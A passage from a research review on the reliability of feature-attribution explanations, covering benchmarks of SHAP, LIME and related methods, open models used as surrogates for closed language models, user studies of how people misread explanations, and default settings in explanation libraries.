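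Agreement can therefore fall because the model relies on different features from the process, or because the explanation misdescribes the model. Linear regression helps to tell these apart. For a fitted model $f(x) = \sum_j \beta_j x_j$, exact calculations give the following results, however strongly the features are correlated:

$$\text{Shapley: } \beta_j\big(x_j - \mathbb{E}[X_j]\big) \qquad \text{Partial dependence slope: } \beta_j \qquad \text{Permutation: } 2\beta_j^2\,\mathrm{Var}(X_j)$$

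LIME's coefficient is also $\beta_j$, apart from scaling. Invented rows do no harm here because a linear model extrapolates the same way everywhere. If agreement drops for the linear regression, the cause must be errors in the fitted weights, differences in how widely the features vary, or approximations in the software. With 50,000 rows, the errors in the weights should be small. If the features and the noise have a variance of 1 and correlation doubles the usual error, each weight is off by about 0.009. That could still swap the ranking of two features with true weights of 0.50 and 0.51.

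Both causes can operate in the other three models. Boosting tends to concentrate importance on whichever correlated feature it picks first, which changes the model itself. All three can also behave oddly on unrealistic rows, which distorts the explanation. Cickovic and Serafino compared the rankings only with the true weights, so the fall to between 0.3 and 0.8 combines the two effects. The combined figure is useful to an economist who wants to know what causes defaults, but it may be much too pessimistic for a bank employee who checks what a model uses.

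### Models whose contributions are known

Carmichael and Scheirer (2023), in *How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?*, compare explanations with the model instead. They use models that add up separate parts:

$$F(x) = \sum_j f_j(x_{D_j})$$

Here $D_j$ is the set of features that part $j$ uses, so each part's contribution to an output is known exactly. If a part uses two features together, the explainer's scores for both are added before being compared with the part's true contribution. The error is the cosine distance, which is 0 when the scores are proportional to the true contributions and 1 when the two are unrelated.

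The table below gives the average errors on real data. SHAPR is a program that estimates conditional Shapley values, and the spline models add up smooth curves. Carmichael and Scheirer did not run SHAPR on the two datasets with gaps.

| Data and model | SHAP | SHAPR | LIME | Partial dependence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston house prices, splines | 0.001 | 0.111 | 0.709 | 0.340 |
| Boston house prices, neural network | 0.001 | 0.209 | 0.182 | 0.278 |
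| Reoffending, splines | 0.000 | | 0.781 | 0.821 |
| Reoffending, neural network | 0.001 | | 0.062 | 0.328 |
| Home equity credit, splines | 0.003 | | 0.949 | 0.795 |
| Home equity credit, neural network | 0.001 | | 0.193 | 0.761 |
| Handwritten digits, neural network | 0.049 | 0.175 | 0.253 | 0.660 |

SHAP's success is largely due to the experiment's design. Exact marginal Shapley values always divide each part's contribution, minus its average, among the features in that part. Carmichael and Scheirer add the average back, so an exact calculation would have no error on any of these models, even with correlated features. SHAP's remaining errors come from its approximations. On 2,000 artificial models, every method did worse as the number of features and interactions grew.

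The other methods score lower partly because they measure a different quantity from the benchmark's. Conditional values share credit among dependent features, which the benchmark counts as an error. For LIME, Carmichael and Scheirer multiply each coefficient by the feature's value. If a part of the model is $x^2$, its contribution at $x = 3$ is 9, but a line fitted close to that point has a slope of 6, which gives 18. The line's intercept of −9 accounts for the difference, but it isn't included in any feature's score.

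The benchmark shows that correlation alone doesn't prevent SHAP from describing an additive model correctly, but it can't detect errors in how SHAP divides credit between features that interact. In the five-year loan example, adding 2 points for an impossible loan changed the marginal scores from $\tfrac12$ and 0 to 1 and $-\tfrac12$. The benchmark would add the two scores in each pair and get $\tfrac12$ both times, so it would mark both explanations correct.

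### Watermarks and bright pixels

Researchers can also create a known answer for an image model by adding a feature, such as a watermark, to the pictures and controlling whether it is informative. In one of the best-known successes of feature attribution, Lapuschkin and colleagues used layer-wise relevance propagation in 2019 to explain a model that distinguished horses from cars. The method highlighted a photographer's watermark that was more common in one class, which seemed to show that the model had learned a shortcut.

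Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, tested whether explanations would highlight the watermark even if it didn't help predict the class. They made three versions of a dataset of 4,800 cat pictures and 4,800 dog pictures. In the first, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had a translucent watermark, so it helped predict the class. In the second, half of each class had the watermark, which made it uninformative. The third had no watermarks. They trained neural networks on each version and applied five explanation methods to them, including integrated gradients and two forms of layer-wise relevance propagation.

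The networks trained on the first version used the watermark. Their chance of ranking a random dog picture above a random cat picture was 0.92 on similar test images and 0.79 when the watermark carried no information. Networks trained on the second version scored 0.89 on both kinds of test image.

The explanations barely reflected this difference. Whichever version the network was trained on, pixels in the watermark area got about twice the average importance when the test image had a watermark, and about the average when it didn't. The presence of a watermark in the test image accounted for 45% to 67% of the variation in this ratio, depending on the method, while whether the watermark had been a useful clue in training accounted for only 2% to 3%. The highest ratios came from networks trained without watermarked images.

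The formulas are part of the reason. Integrated gradients multiplies a pixel's average gradient by its distance from the baseline, which is usually black, so a bright pixel gets a higher score than a dark one with the same average gradient. Clark and colleagues checked the role of brightness by reversing the colour code, so that higher numbers meant darker pixels. The pictures contained the same information, and the networks classified them about as well as before. But a watermark now lowered the importance of the area it covered, for integrated gradients in two of the three training conditions and for two other methods in all three.

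A second experiment used 15,000 pictures of animals and 15,000 of vehicles, with the brightness of whole images changed. Networks that had learned to use brightness as a clue scored 0.97 on similar images and 0.64 when brightness was uninformative. Four of the five methods gave brightness more importance in brighter pictures, regardless of how the network had learned to use it.

A high score for an uninformative watermark may still describe the network accurately. An unfamiliar watermark may disturb the output, and a network trained with uninformative watermarks may use those pixels to cancel their effect on the rest of the picture, which would make them suppressors. But the results show that a highlighted watermark isn't enough to conclude that the model learned a shortcut. Testing the network on images where the watermark was no longer a clue revealed the shortcut much more clearly.

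### Removing correlation before training

If correlated features cause problems, one remedy is whitening, which transforms the data to remove the correlations. In *The effect of whitening on explanation performance*, Clark, Karastoyanov and colleagues (2026) tested four forms of whitening and a related technique, partial regression, with 16 attribution methods. Their images were 8 × 8 pixels, and each contained one or both of two four-pixel shapes on a noisy background. Smoothing the noise made neighbouring pixels correlated, which turned background pixels into suppressors. The researchers then measured how many of the highest-scoring pixels belonged to the shapes.

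Smoothing the background made the explanations less accurate. Three of the five transformations brought average accuracy nearly back to the level for uncorrelated noise, although the benefit varied considerably between attribution methods. These three are symmetric, meaning they treat every pixel the same way. The other two helped less. Partial regression subtracts from each pixel the value predicted from the other pixels, and Cholesky whitening processes the pixels in a fixed order and leaves the first one unchanged.

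In a calculation with one informative feature and one suppressor, by contrast, only partial regression reduced the suppressor's weight in the best linear model to zero. Cholesky whitening, for example, leaves weights of 1.41 and −0.97 when the noise correlation is 0.8 and both noise variances are 1. But in this example partial regression replaces the informative feature $x_1$ with $x_1 - 0.8x_2$, which includes the suppressor $x_2$. A lender that called this new feature "income" would hide the suppressor's role, so its explanation would still be misleading.

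As tested in these experiments, whitening also can't repair the explanations of a model already in use, because Clark and colleagues trained new models on the transformed images.

### Studying one language model in place of another

In the experiments so far, the researchers could query or open the model they were explaining. People who use a commercial language model through its interface can't see inside it, so some researchers study an open model instead and assume that the results carry over. In *Surrogate Fidelity*, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) tested that assumption on eleven models from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families.

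Their main test used 3,270 true-or-false questions, each with a short passage containing the evidence. They measured a model's confidence in "true" by its log-odds, then removed one sentence of the prompt at a time to see how much the log-odds changed:

$$\ell(x) = \log P(\text{true} \mid x) - \log P(\text{false} \mid x), \qquad \Delta\ell_i = \ell(x) - \ell(x \text{ without sentence } i)$$

The change $\Delta\ell_i$ is the attribution for sentence $i$. The squared correlation between two models' log-odds, or between their attributions, is 1 if a straight line predicts one model's values perfectly from the other's, and 0 if it doesn't help at all. The median over all 55 pairs of models was 0.72 for log-odds and 0.45 for attributions. For pairs of an open and a closed model, the medians were 0.67 and 0.40.

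These figures suggest that models often agree on the answer for different reasons, but the comparison is partly an artefact. Suppose two models give log-odds that centre on $+m$ for true statements and $-m$ for false ones, and vary around those centres with a standard deviation of $m/2$. Even if the variation in one model is unrelated to that in the other, the squared correlation is

$$\left(\frac{m^2}{m^2 + m^2/4}\right)^2 = 0.64$$

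Such models agree on which statements are true but not on which cases are clear and which doubtful. When Chlenski and colleagues separated the questions by their correct answer, the gap shrank or disappeared. It reversed when they kept only questions both models had answered correctly.

| Questions included | Agreement on predictions | Agreement on attributions |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.72 | 0.45 |
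| Correct answer is "true" | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| Correct answer is "false" | 0.41 | 0.43 |
| Both models right, answer is "true" | 0.21 | 0.56 |
| Both models right, answer is "false" | 0.20 | 0.51 |

The attribution agreement of 0.45 fell to 0.18 when the attributions were shuffled among sentences with the same role and position in the prompt, for questions on which each model gave the same answers. Most of that 0.18 came from removing the question itself, which makes any model less sure of its answer. With only the passage sentences, the observed agreement was 0.40 and the shuffled agreement 0.02. Random variation between repeated runs can't explain why agreement was only 0.45, since it would still allow at least 0.91 for every pair.

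When the researchers removed one word at a time, median agreement on attributions fell to 0.17, while median agreement on predictions stayed at 0.72. An auditor who used an open model to find the word behind a closed model's answer would therefore have much weaker evidence than one who used it to find the sentence.

### Attention patterns match but explain little

White-box access to the open model doesn't necessarily help. Many researchers have used attention weights as explanations. These are numbers inside a language model that determine how much it draws on each earlier word when it processes the next one. Chlenski and colleagues found that average attention to each sentence was very similar across the open models, with a median squared correlation of 0.90. But one model's attention had a squared correlation of only 0.002 with another model's attributions.

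This comparison is a little unfair to attention, because attention can't be negative, while a sentence can make the answer "true" either more or less likely. Attention was better at predicting the size of the effect alone, with a figure of 0.20, or 0.14 for passage sentences only. A better predictor was how much removing a passage sentence changed the open model's final internal state, which explained 0.43 of the variation in the size of the sentence's effect on another model. This measurement still doesn't show the direction of the effect.

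### Explaining closed models through open ones

An open model can sometimes be a good guide to a closed one. Chlenski and colleagues used the open model Qwen 2.5-14B to find the passage sentence that mattered most to GPT-4o. They ranked the questions by how strongly Qwen's answer depended on a single sentence, which requires no access to GPT-4o. In the top third, the two models had the same most important sentence 82% of the time, compared with 47% for the rest. A random choice would have matched GPT-4o's sentence 29% of the time in the top third, and choosing the sentence that shared the most words with the question would have matched it 63% of the time. Ranking by Qwen's confidence in its answer didn't help.

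The approach works worst where an auditor would most want an explanation. When one of the six hosted models gave a wrong answer and Qwen gave the right one, the two had the same top sentence only 40% to 49% of the time, even in the top third. When both gave the same wrong answer, they had the same top sentence 66% to 80% of the time. An open model may therefore help identify the source of an error it shares with the closed model, but it is a poor guide to errors that only the closed model makes.

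*RoPE-LIME* (Picov and Goru, 2026) uses an open Qwen model to explain an answer that GPT-4o-mini gives once. The Qwen model calculates how likely that answer would be with various parts of the prompt hidden, and a LIME-style regression turns the results into scores for those parts. On 50 questions, the method had an F1 score of 0.51, compared with 0.37 for an earlier method that queried GPT-4o-mini for every change to the prompt. F1 combines the share of chosen words that are correct with the share of correct words that are chosen.

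However, "correct" here means the five words in each question that people had labelled as influential. If GPT-4o-mini relied on other words, a method that found them would score lower than one that matched the human labels. The experiment shows that the open model's explanations look more sensible to people, but not that they describe GPT-4o-mini more accurately.

Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues (2026), in *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates*, train a new surrogate model using only the closed model's text. The surrogate learns to distinguish real prompt-response pairs from mismatched ones, then helps train a second network that identifies the prompt sentences behind a chosen response sentence. Training takes 20,000 queries, and explanations need no more after that. Their version of LIME needs about 1,000 queries per prompt, so the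 new method uses fewer queries in total after about 20 prompts.

They also tested their explanations against the behaviour of the model being explained, which had to write short biographies from lists of facts. They gave the model only the selected sentences, then only the remaining ones, and measured how much better the first output preserved the original statement. For Llama 3.1, judged by whether the new text still implied the statement, the difference was 0.108 for the new method, 0.131 for LIME, −0.244 for a random selection and 0.060 for choosing the facts whose words reappeared in the response.

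That ranking depended on the measure. Simple word matching scored 0.725 on the probability of reproducing the original wording, while the new method scored only 0.124. Word matching suits this task because a biography repeats many of the facts supplied for it. The test also covered only Llama and Gemma, two open model families that Rezaee and colleagues treated as closed, so it doesn't show how well the method explains a commercial model.

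### What the commercial interfaces return

Chlenski and colleagues' test of a substitute model requires the closed model's log-probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities it assigns to possible next words or parts of words. They left out the Claude and GPT-5 families because these don't give users those values. The hosted models they included returned values for only the 19 most likely options. When a model was nearly certain, the opposite answer could be missing from the list, and the researchers had to drop that measurement. For pairs involving GPT-4.1, 75% of the sentences typically remained.

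Posts on developer forums suggest that access to log-probabilities can depend on a model's settings. In spring 2026, a contributor to *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, quoted an error message from the GPT-5 series: "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models." According to a post in *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, the restriction dates from o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model. But in January 2026 the user who started *GPT-5.1/5.2* reported getting log-probabilities from both models with reasoning switched off, except when the answer had to follow a fixed data format. Chlenski and colleagues obtained log-probabilities from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, while a user in *Get logprobs at output token level* got an error when requesting them from Gemini 2.0 Flash.

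A researcher without access to log-probabilities could ask the same question many times and count the answers. This works when the model is uncertain but not when it is confident. Suppose that removing a sentence lowers the log-odds of "true" from 15 to 10. The model would still answer "false" only about once in 22,000 attempts, so a thousand repetitions would probably all give "true" with or without the sentence, and the sentence would seem to have no effect.

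A successful check can also go out of date. Chlenski and colleagues got identical results from five consecutive runs of Gemini, but these correlated at only 0.925 with results they had collected about two months earlier, because the hosted model had changed.

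## Studies of people who receive explanations

Even an explanation that describes the model correctly can fail if the recipient misreads it or has no use for it. To find out how often this happens, researchers give people explanations and record what they decide, what they conclude and how confident they are.

### Eight kinds of Shapley value in fraud and credit reviews

In April 2026, Oliveira e Silva and colleagues tested whether the choice of value function matters to people who read Shapley scores. Their 37 participants, including five professional fraud analysts, completed 3,735 case reviews. The cases came from five datasets, two on credit and one each on card fraud, income and risks in pregnancy. For each case, participants saw the model's risk score, a bar chart of the four features with the largest Shapley values, and short sentences generated from those values. In the control condition,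 they got no explanation. Participants decided whether each case was a risk, rated their confidence as weak, moderate or strong, and rated each explanation as clear or confusing.

The table gives the results as odds ratios, where 1 means no effect. Accuracy and confidence are relative to no explanation, and clarity is relative to the average explanation.

| Value function | Where the unknown features come from | Accuracy | Confidence | Clarity |
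|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero baseline | Zeros | 1.04 | 1.20 | 0.57 |
| Mean baseline | Averages | 1.05 | 1.49 | 1.17 |
| Uniform | Any value in a fixed range | 0.84 | 1.02 | 0.79 |
| Marginal | A random real row | 0.76 | 1.11 | 1.18 |
| Joint-marginal | A separate random row for each feature | 1.19 | 1.20 | 1.52 |
| Conditional | Real rows similar to the case | 0.99 | 1.58 | 1.23 |
| Counterfactual | Changed rows that reach a different output | 1.02 | 1.55 | 1.25 |
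| Filtered conditional | Real rows whose output is in a chosen range | 0.79 | 1.30 | 0.68 |

No value function reliably changed accuracy, but the estimates are rough. If people are right 75% of the time without an explanation, joint-marginal values would raise this to an estimated 78%, with a 95% range from about 71% to 84%, so a useful benefit remains possible. Explanations didn't save time. The median review took 16% longer with zero-baseline values than with no explanation.

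Confidence rose most with conditional, counterfactual and mean-baseline values. An odds ratio of 1.58 would, for example, raise the share of decisions made with strong confidence from 50% to about 61%. Confidence hardly changed with uniform and marginal values, so the paper's statement that explanations "consistently increased decision confidence" is too strong.

Oliveira e Silva and colleagues warn of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's output without checking it. They infer this risk from the gap between confidence and accuracy, which is weaker evidence than a count of how often people accepted wrong scores. The pattern is still worrying, partly because the two types of explanation that raised confidence the most were also the least accurately computed. To get results in milliseconds, they trained neural networks to approximate the Shapley values. The approximation had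 the same top feature as a slower calculation only 63% of the time for conditional values and 53% for counterfactual values, compared with at least 80% for the others.

The lack of any gain in accuracy fits Chen and colleagues' argument that an explanation can't help people spot a model's errors unless they have some intuition about the task. On four of the five datasets, at most 13% of participants reported knowing the subject. Five fraud analysts are too few to show whether experts would benefit.

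The researchers also checked whether standard measures of explanation quality predicted people's ratings. Deletion removes features in order of importance and records how quickly the model becomes uncertain. Sparsity measures how far the scores concentrate on a few features. None of the measures predicted higher clarity or confidence. Zero-baseline values did best on deletion and filtered conditional values were the sparsest, but participants rated these two the least clear. The measures may still be useful for checking whether an explanation fits the model, since a clear explanation can be wrong. The test also put sparsity at a disadvantage, because the screen always displayed four features, however many had non-zero scores.

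Participants rated joint-marginal values the clearest, though the lead over conditional and counterfactual values is small compared with the uncertainty in the estimates. Joint-marginal values treat all features as independent, and Oliveira e Silva and colleagues suggest that people may find this logic easier to follow. A lender that chose its explanations by clarity alone could end up with a method that relies heavily on unrealistic applicants.

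In the five-year loan example, suppose again that the model gives 2 extra points to a small loan with a large repayment. Real applicants score $\tfrac12$ on average, and the ordinary marginal rule uses this as the base value. The joint-marginal rule draws the loan and the repayment separately, so its base value includes two combinations that don't exist:

$$\tfrac14\big[f(0,0) + f(0,1) + f(1,0) + f(1,1)\big] = \tfrac14(0 + 0 + 3 + 1) = 1$$

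An applicant with a small loan and a small repayment scores 1, twice the real average. The joint-marginal scores are $\tfrac34$ for the loan and $-\tfrac34$ for the repayment. They add up to zero, so the applicant appears to be exactly average.

### Placebo explanations

Comparing an explanation with no explanation can't separate the effect of the explanation's content from the effect of seeing a chart. Dinu, Bigham and Kolter (2020) addressed this by including a placebo in an experiment with 796 online workers, reported in *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations*. They trained models to predict the prices of Airbnb listings in New York or Los Angeles and tested them all on New York listings, where the New York models were more accurate. Participants saw bar charts explaining one New York model and one Los Angeles model, and chose the model they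 expected to be more accurate. Some saw SHAP values, some saw the weights of a linear regression (ridge or lasso), and the placebo group saw random bars.

| Explanation | Correct choices, 19 features | Correct choices, 8 more features |
|---|---|---|
| Random bars | 49.5% | 60.2% |
| Ridge regression | 55.1% | 46.7% |
| Lasso regression | 54.1% | 54.3% |
| SHAP | 52.6% | 69.5% |

With the larger set of features, people who saw random bars as a placebo were right 60.2% of the time. Dinu and colleagues suspect that these people ignored the instructions and chose whichever model had the smaller error on the example shown, which would have given the right answer in six cases out of ten. SHAP's advantage was 19.5 percentage points over guessing but only 9.3 points over random bars. Ridge regression, whose weights many researchers consider easy to interpret, did worse than random bars.

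The Shapley audit had no placebo, so some of the increase in confidence could have come from seeing any chart. But all its charts had the same design, and confidence rose much more with some value functions than with others, which suggests that the charts' content also mattered.

### Confidence and accuracy in other tasks

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) describes a similar gap between confidence and accuracy. Participants answered difficult questions alone, then saw an AI's answer and then an explanation. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% when they saw the AI's answer, but the explanation did not raise it further. Their average confidence was 3.66 at the start, 3.61 after the AI's answer and 3.81 after the explanation. Because the explanation always came last, some of this increase could be due to the extra time to think. Participants had learned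 that the AI was right about 76% of the time, and they would have done much better by always accepting its answer.

Explanations don't always raise confidence. *Show me the evidence* (2026), a fact-checking experiment with about 200 people, found that the type of explanation made no difference to confidence, although people who knew nothing about a claim rated explanations of the AI's verdict as more useful than no explanation. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) also reports no significant change in confidence, or in how often participants accepted the AI's advice, although they welcomed the explanations. Eye tracking showed that they looked more at the explanation and less at the shift plan they were deciding on. An explanation can therefore distract people from the evidence they need to check the advice, even if it doesn't make them more confident.

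Some studies, such as Senoner and colleagues' study of radiologists, find a benefit from explanations, and the recipients' expertise may explain why. A radiologist can check a highlighted patch on an X-ray, but most people can't check a bar chart about a stranger's loan in a comparable way. But the studies also differ in their tasks, explanations and models, so comparing them doesn't show how much of the difference in results is due to expertise.

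### How correct an explanation has to be

Developers often assume that more correct explanations help people understand the model better. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* with 200 people who had at least a bachelor's degree. Participants saw jagged curves and predicted whether an AI would label each one A or B. The label depended on a short section of the curve, a peak for A or a valley for B, hidden among random ups and downs of similar size. A heatmap marked where to look but not which label was right.

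The researchers centred the heatmap on the correct section for one group and shifted it for the other three, so that it covered 85%, 70% or 55% of that section. Everyone practised on 20 curves with feedback and then predicted the labels of 20 more without feedback. Guessing would give 50% accuracy.

| Overlap with the correct section | Average accuracy | Participants who described the rule correctly |
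|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

People were clearly less accurate when explanations were 70% correct than when they were 100% correct, but a further reduction to 55% made no meaningful difference. The comparison between 100% and 85% was inconclusive. At 70%, the heatmap still covered 21 of the 30 points in the correct section, yet people did little better than guessing. Errors that look minor on a measure of correctness can therefore stop people from learning how a model works. The 70% figure can't be applied to other measures, such as the rank correlations of 0.3 to 0.8 in Cickovic and Serafino's simulation, because they use a different scale.

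Even fully correct heatmaps helped only some people. Of the 51 participants who saw them, 23 predicted at least 80% of the labels correctly, and many of the rest stayed near 50%. Only 12 of those 23 could describe the rule, though some of the others may have learned it without being able to put it into words.

Participants were also poor judges of their own understanding. When the heatmaps were fully correct, 59% agreed that they understood how the AI worked. At 70% overlap 40% still agreed, and at 55% overlap 37% did, although hardly anyone in those two groups could describe the rule. Asking recipients whether they understand an explanation could therefore fail to reveal a serious fault in it.

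Baer and colleagues simulated the AI in this experiment, which let them control exactly how correct each explanation was. Real explanations may go wrong in ways other than pointing slightly to one side. Every participant saw a heatmap, so the experiment can't show whether the poor heatmaps were merely useless or did harm by drawing attention to the wrong place.

### Reading more into an explanation than it contains

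People can also draw false conclusions from a correct explanation. Xuan, Small and colleagues (2023), in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, gave 200 people correct explanations of simple models and asked them to judge statements that followed from the explanation and statements about things it did not cover. Feature importance and a picture of the decision boundary were the easiest explanations to understand, but they led to more false conclusions than counterfactuals or a description of the model's structure. People who drew false conclusions were more confident than those who recognised the limits of the explanation.

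*Explanation Navigator*, by three of the same researchers, studies how these mistakes arise. The researchers interviewed nine people without training in machine learning about an applicant, Alex, who wanted a higher credit card limit. Each participant saw SHAP scores, a counterfactual and curves showing how Alex's score would change with each feature. Participants usually understood the information in an explanation, but when asked for something it did not contain, they seldom said it was missing and made an assumption instead. Four read the sign of a SHAP score as the direction in which Alex should change the feature. Seven thought that the features in the counterfactual had mattered most to the original decision, and all nine judged importance from the slope or shape of the curves.

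Showing participants all three explanations on one screen didn't reliably correct these mistakes, even though the explanations together contained every answer. Some participants took agreement between two explanations as proof that they had read the first one correctly. A chatbot that responded to each question with a suitable explanation also left many mistakes uncorrected, because it never told people what was wrong with their original inference.

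The researchers then built a chatbot that does this and tested it with 316 people. One group saw only the explanation with a short description. A second group could put questions to a limited version of the chatbot, which told them when an explanation couldn't answer their question and why. A third group used the full version, which also provided an explanation that could. The researchers then tested everyone on new applicants without the chatbot, always allowing "cannot tell from this explanation" as an answer.

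| Questions | Explanation only | Limits explained | Limits explained and another explanation provided |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP: answer not in the explanation | 28.7% correct | 49.7% | 65.7% |
| SHAP: answer in the explanation | 67.6% correct | 79.2% | 80.4% |
| Curves: answer not in the explanation | 16.4% correct | 34.3% | 60.6% |

The guidance helped considerably. People also did better on the questions that the explanation could answer, so they had not simply learned to choose "cannot tell" more often. Even with full guidance, they got more than a third of the unanswerable questions wrong.

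The test may also overstate how well the guidance would work elsewhere. The chatbot used a list of known mistakes that included those from the interviews, and the test covered the same kinds of mistake. A lender would have to anticipate its own customers' mistakes. People who used a chatbot also spent about 16 minutes on the study, compared with 10 for the others, and took the test straight afterwards. A lender's customers might read the explanation weeks before acting on it.

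### From the model to the world

Some of the most harmful misreadings concern cause and effect, because they can lead people to make changes in their lives that don't help. Tešić and Hahn (2022), in *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions*, asked 93 people to advise a friend, Tom, who wanted a higher salary. The participants considered nine factors. Some, such as an advanced degree, could plausibly raise a salary. Others, such as renting a penthouse, were more likely to result from a higher salary, and a few, such as owning an office plant, seemed irrelevant.

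A control group heard nothing about AI. A second group learned that an AI used these factors and predicted a salary below £30,000 for Tom. A third group also got a counterfactual for each factor, for example that the AI would have predicted at least £30,000 if Tom had owned an office plant. The third group recommended the changes more strongly than the other two, but compared with the second group, they did not expect the factors to be better predictors of salary. The counterfactuals therefore seem to have changed people's beliefs about what causes a higher salary, and not just about what correlates with one. The effect was small, accounting for about 3% of the variation in answers, and was not significant for education and sector of employment, which people already thought would help.

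A second experiment, with 271 people, found the same result and tested a warning. Some participants read that the AI had learned correlations and that its explanations did not show what causes a higher salary. With this note, people who saw counterfactuals gave recommendations no stronger than those given by people who saw only a prediction. The researchers repeated the note before the questions, so a single line at the bottom of a refusal letter might have less effect. They had also invented the counterfactuals and asked only for advice, so nobody had to spend money or time acting on it.

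People also read feature attributions causally. In *EUCA* (2021), participants who wanted to improve a predicted house price or health outcome tended to assume that the factors in an explanation caused the outcome. They looked for factors they could control, and only a few asked for stronger evidence, especially when their health was at stake. Researchers make the same mistake. Sarpong and Commey list causal misreadings in published papers, including the claim that raising a feature by one unit would change the prediction by that feature's attribution score.

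People can still learn from counterfactuals. In *Features of Explainability* (2022), people who received them reasoned more accurately than a control group about how a system used its features. But a counterfactual can improve someone's understanding of the model and still mislead them about the world. A loan applicant needs to know about both, because the lender's model determines the loan decision, but a new job or a larger savings balance also has effects outside the model.

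### Experts on data protection law

Under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, people can contest certain fully automated decisions. In *The explanation dialogues*, State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues (2025) asked legal experts whether common explanations would help a bank customer do so. They contacted about thirty experts, received nine usable questionnaires and held six interviews. The experts took the role of a bank's legal adviser after a random forest had rejected a customer's credit application. Each saw a SHAP chart of the whole model and two of three explanations of the individual decision: a SHAP chart, a set of counterfactuals, or a pair of rules, one for the refusal and one for approval.

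The experts found the chart of the whole model the least helpful because it contained nothing about the customer's own case. A small majority thought the counterfactuals would help a customer contest the decision, but not that they would show whether it was lawful and fair. One expert said that counterfactuals might please customers by telling them how to improve their creditworthiness, but would not help them assess the risk of discrimination. The experts were divided on the individual SHAP chart. One participant wrote of customers that "they can contest the decision even if they do not understand the explanation."

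The participants' answers hardly differed between a customer the model had correctly classed as high-risk and one it had classed wrongly. In the questionnaire, they also saw no conflict between the interests of the bank and the customer, although some did in the interviews. Bordt and colleagues, by contrast, consider this conflict the main reason to distrust a lender's explanations. State and colleagues assumed in their scenario that the bank would voluntarily give truthful explanations, so the study didn't test explanations meant to mislead.

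The study had nine experts, and only four of them judged the pair of rules, so it is too small to rank the methods. But it does show that legal experts can struggle with explanations meant for ordinary customers. Several asked for plain text instead of charts, and one said an ordinary user would need training. The experts only gave opinions, though, and nobody tried to use one of these explanations to contest a decision.

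### Assumptions that remain untested

Participants in these experiments usually judged an invented case or somebody else's, such as Alex's credit limit or Tom's salary. Someone who has been refused a loan has more reason to study an explanation, but also more reason to see a way to get the loan when there isn't one. Researchers would have to follow real applicants to find out which effect is stronger, and whether those who act on the advice are approved when they apply again.

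It is also unclear whether recipients know what a score is measured against. The Shapley audit changed the reference values behind the scores, but participants were asked only whether the explanation was clear. A participant could have found a chart clear while comparing the applicant with the wrong group. Researchers could test this directly by showing people the same chart with and without its base value and reference group, then asking whether the applicant's income was low compared with all applicants or only with successful ones.

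Günther and colleagues' theorems about background knowledge suggest another experiment. Researchers could tell half the participants the maximum depth of the model's tree, for example, and ask everyone to predict the decisions for other applicants. Even if the information makes an explanation useful in theory, people might not be able to work out what follows from it.

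## Evidence from software defaults, credit notices and the law

Most analysts use an existing library to explain their models, often with its default settings. Lenders must also follow rules about what they tell the applicants they refuse.

### Default settings

The SHAP library has an explainer for tree models such as random forests and XGBoost. If the analyst supplies background data, the explainer fills in unknown features using the marginal value function, which the library calls "interventional". Without background data, it follows the branches of each tree. Where a split depends on an unknown feature, it follows both branches and weights them by the number of training examples that went down each. The library calls this rule "tree path dependent".

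The five-year loans show how much this can matter. Suppose the training data contain 500 large loans with large repayments, 499 small loans with small repayments, and one record mistyped as a small loan with a large repayment. A model scores these three groups 0, 1 and 3, respectively. Two different trees can give all 1,000 records these scores. One checks the loan first and then, for small loans, the repayment. The other checks the repayment first and then, for large repayments, the loan. For an applicant with a small loan and a small repayment, with all 1,000 records as the background data, the SHAP scores for loan and repayment are as follows.

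| Tree | No background data | Background data supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Checks the loan first | 0.501 and −0.003 | 1.000 and −0.502 |
| Checks the repayment first | 0.750 and −0.252 | 0.750 and −0.252 |

With the first tree, supplying an optional argument changes the repayment's score from negligible to large and negative. The path-dependent rule gives little weight to the mistyped record there, because only one small loan in 500 took that branch. This is not the case with the second tree. When only the loan size is known, the rule sends 501 of every 1,000 cases down the large-repayment branch, where a small loan gets the score of 3. The exact conditional scores would be 0.251 and 0.247 for both trees, so the path-dependent rule is a poor substitute for the conditional one.

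*Understanding Interventional TreeSHAP* (2022) describes the interventional version as changing features without considering their joint distribution. SHAP's documentation instead says that this option handles dependence by "the rules dictated by causal inference", and cites Janzing and colleagues. Their argument concerns edits to a program's input fields, but a user could easily think that the scores account for causes in the world. The tree explainer's documentation doesn't warn that the option creates combinations of features that never occur.

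The tree explainer in shapiq, another Shapley library, instead uses the path-dependent rule unless the analyst selects the interventional one by name. For models that aren't trees, SHAP's kernel explainer always uses the marginal rule.

SHAP's documentation includes a warning about units. The default scores add up to log-odds for an XGBoost classifier but to a probability for a scikit-learn random forest. A score of −0.5 in log-odds lowers a probability of 70% to 59%, but a probability of 95% only to 92%. Recipients therefore need to know which scale a score is on.

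LIME's software draws each feature separately when it alters rows of a table, so it too can pair small loans with large repayments. By default it also sorts numbers into quartiles, four bands that each hold a quarter of the training data. If one band of incomes runs from £40,000 to £52,000, a raise from £48,000 to £52,000 leaves the applicant in the same band. That raise would be enough for a loan under the rule that adds income in thousands to four times the years in the job, but LIME's coefficient for the band cannot show the raise's effect.

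DiCE, a popular counterfactual library, lets every feature change unless the analyst specifies which ones may, and it keeps each numeric feature within its range in the training data. These ranges rule out a negative income, but they still allow implausible combinations, such as a £30,000 loan with a £100 repayment, and recommendations no one can follow, such as becoming younger.

Software documentation shows what happens if an analyst keeps the default settings, but not how many analysts do so or how often the resulting explanation misleads someone.

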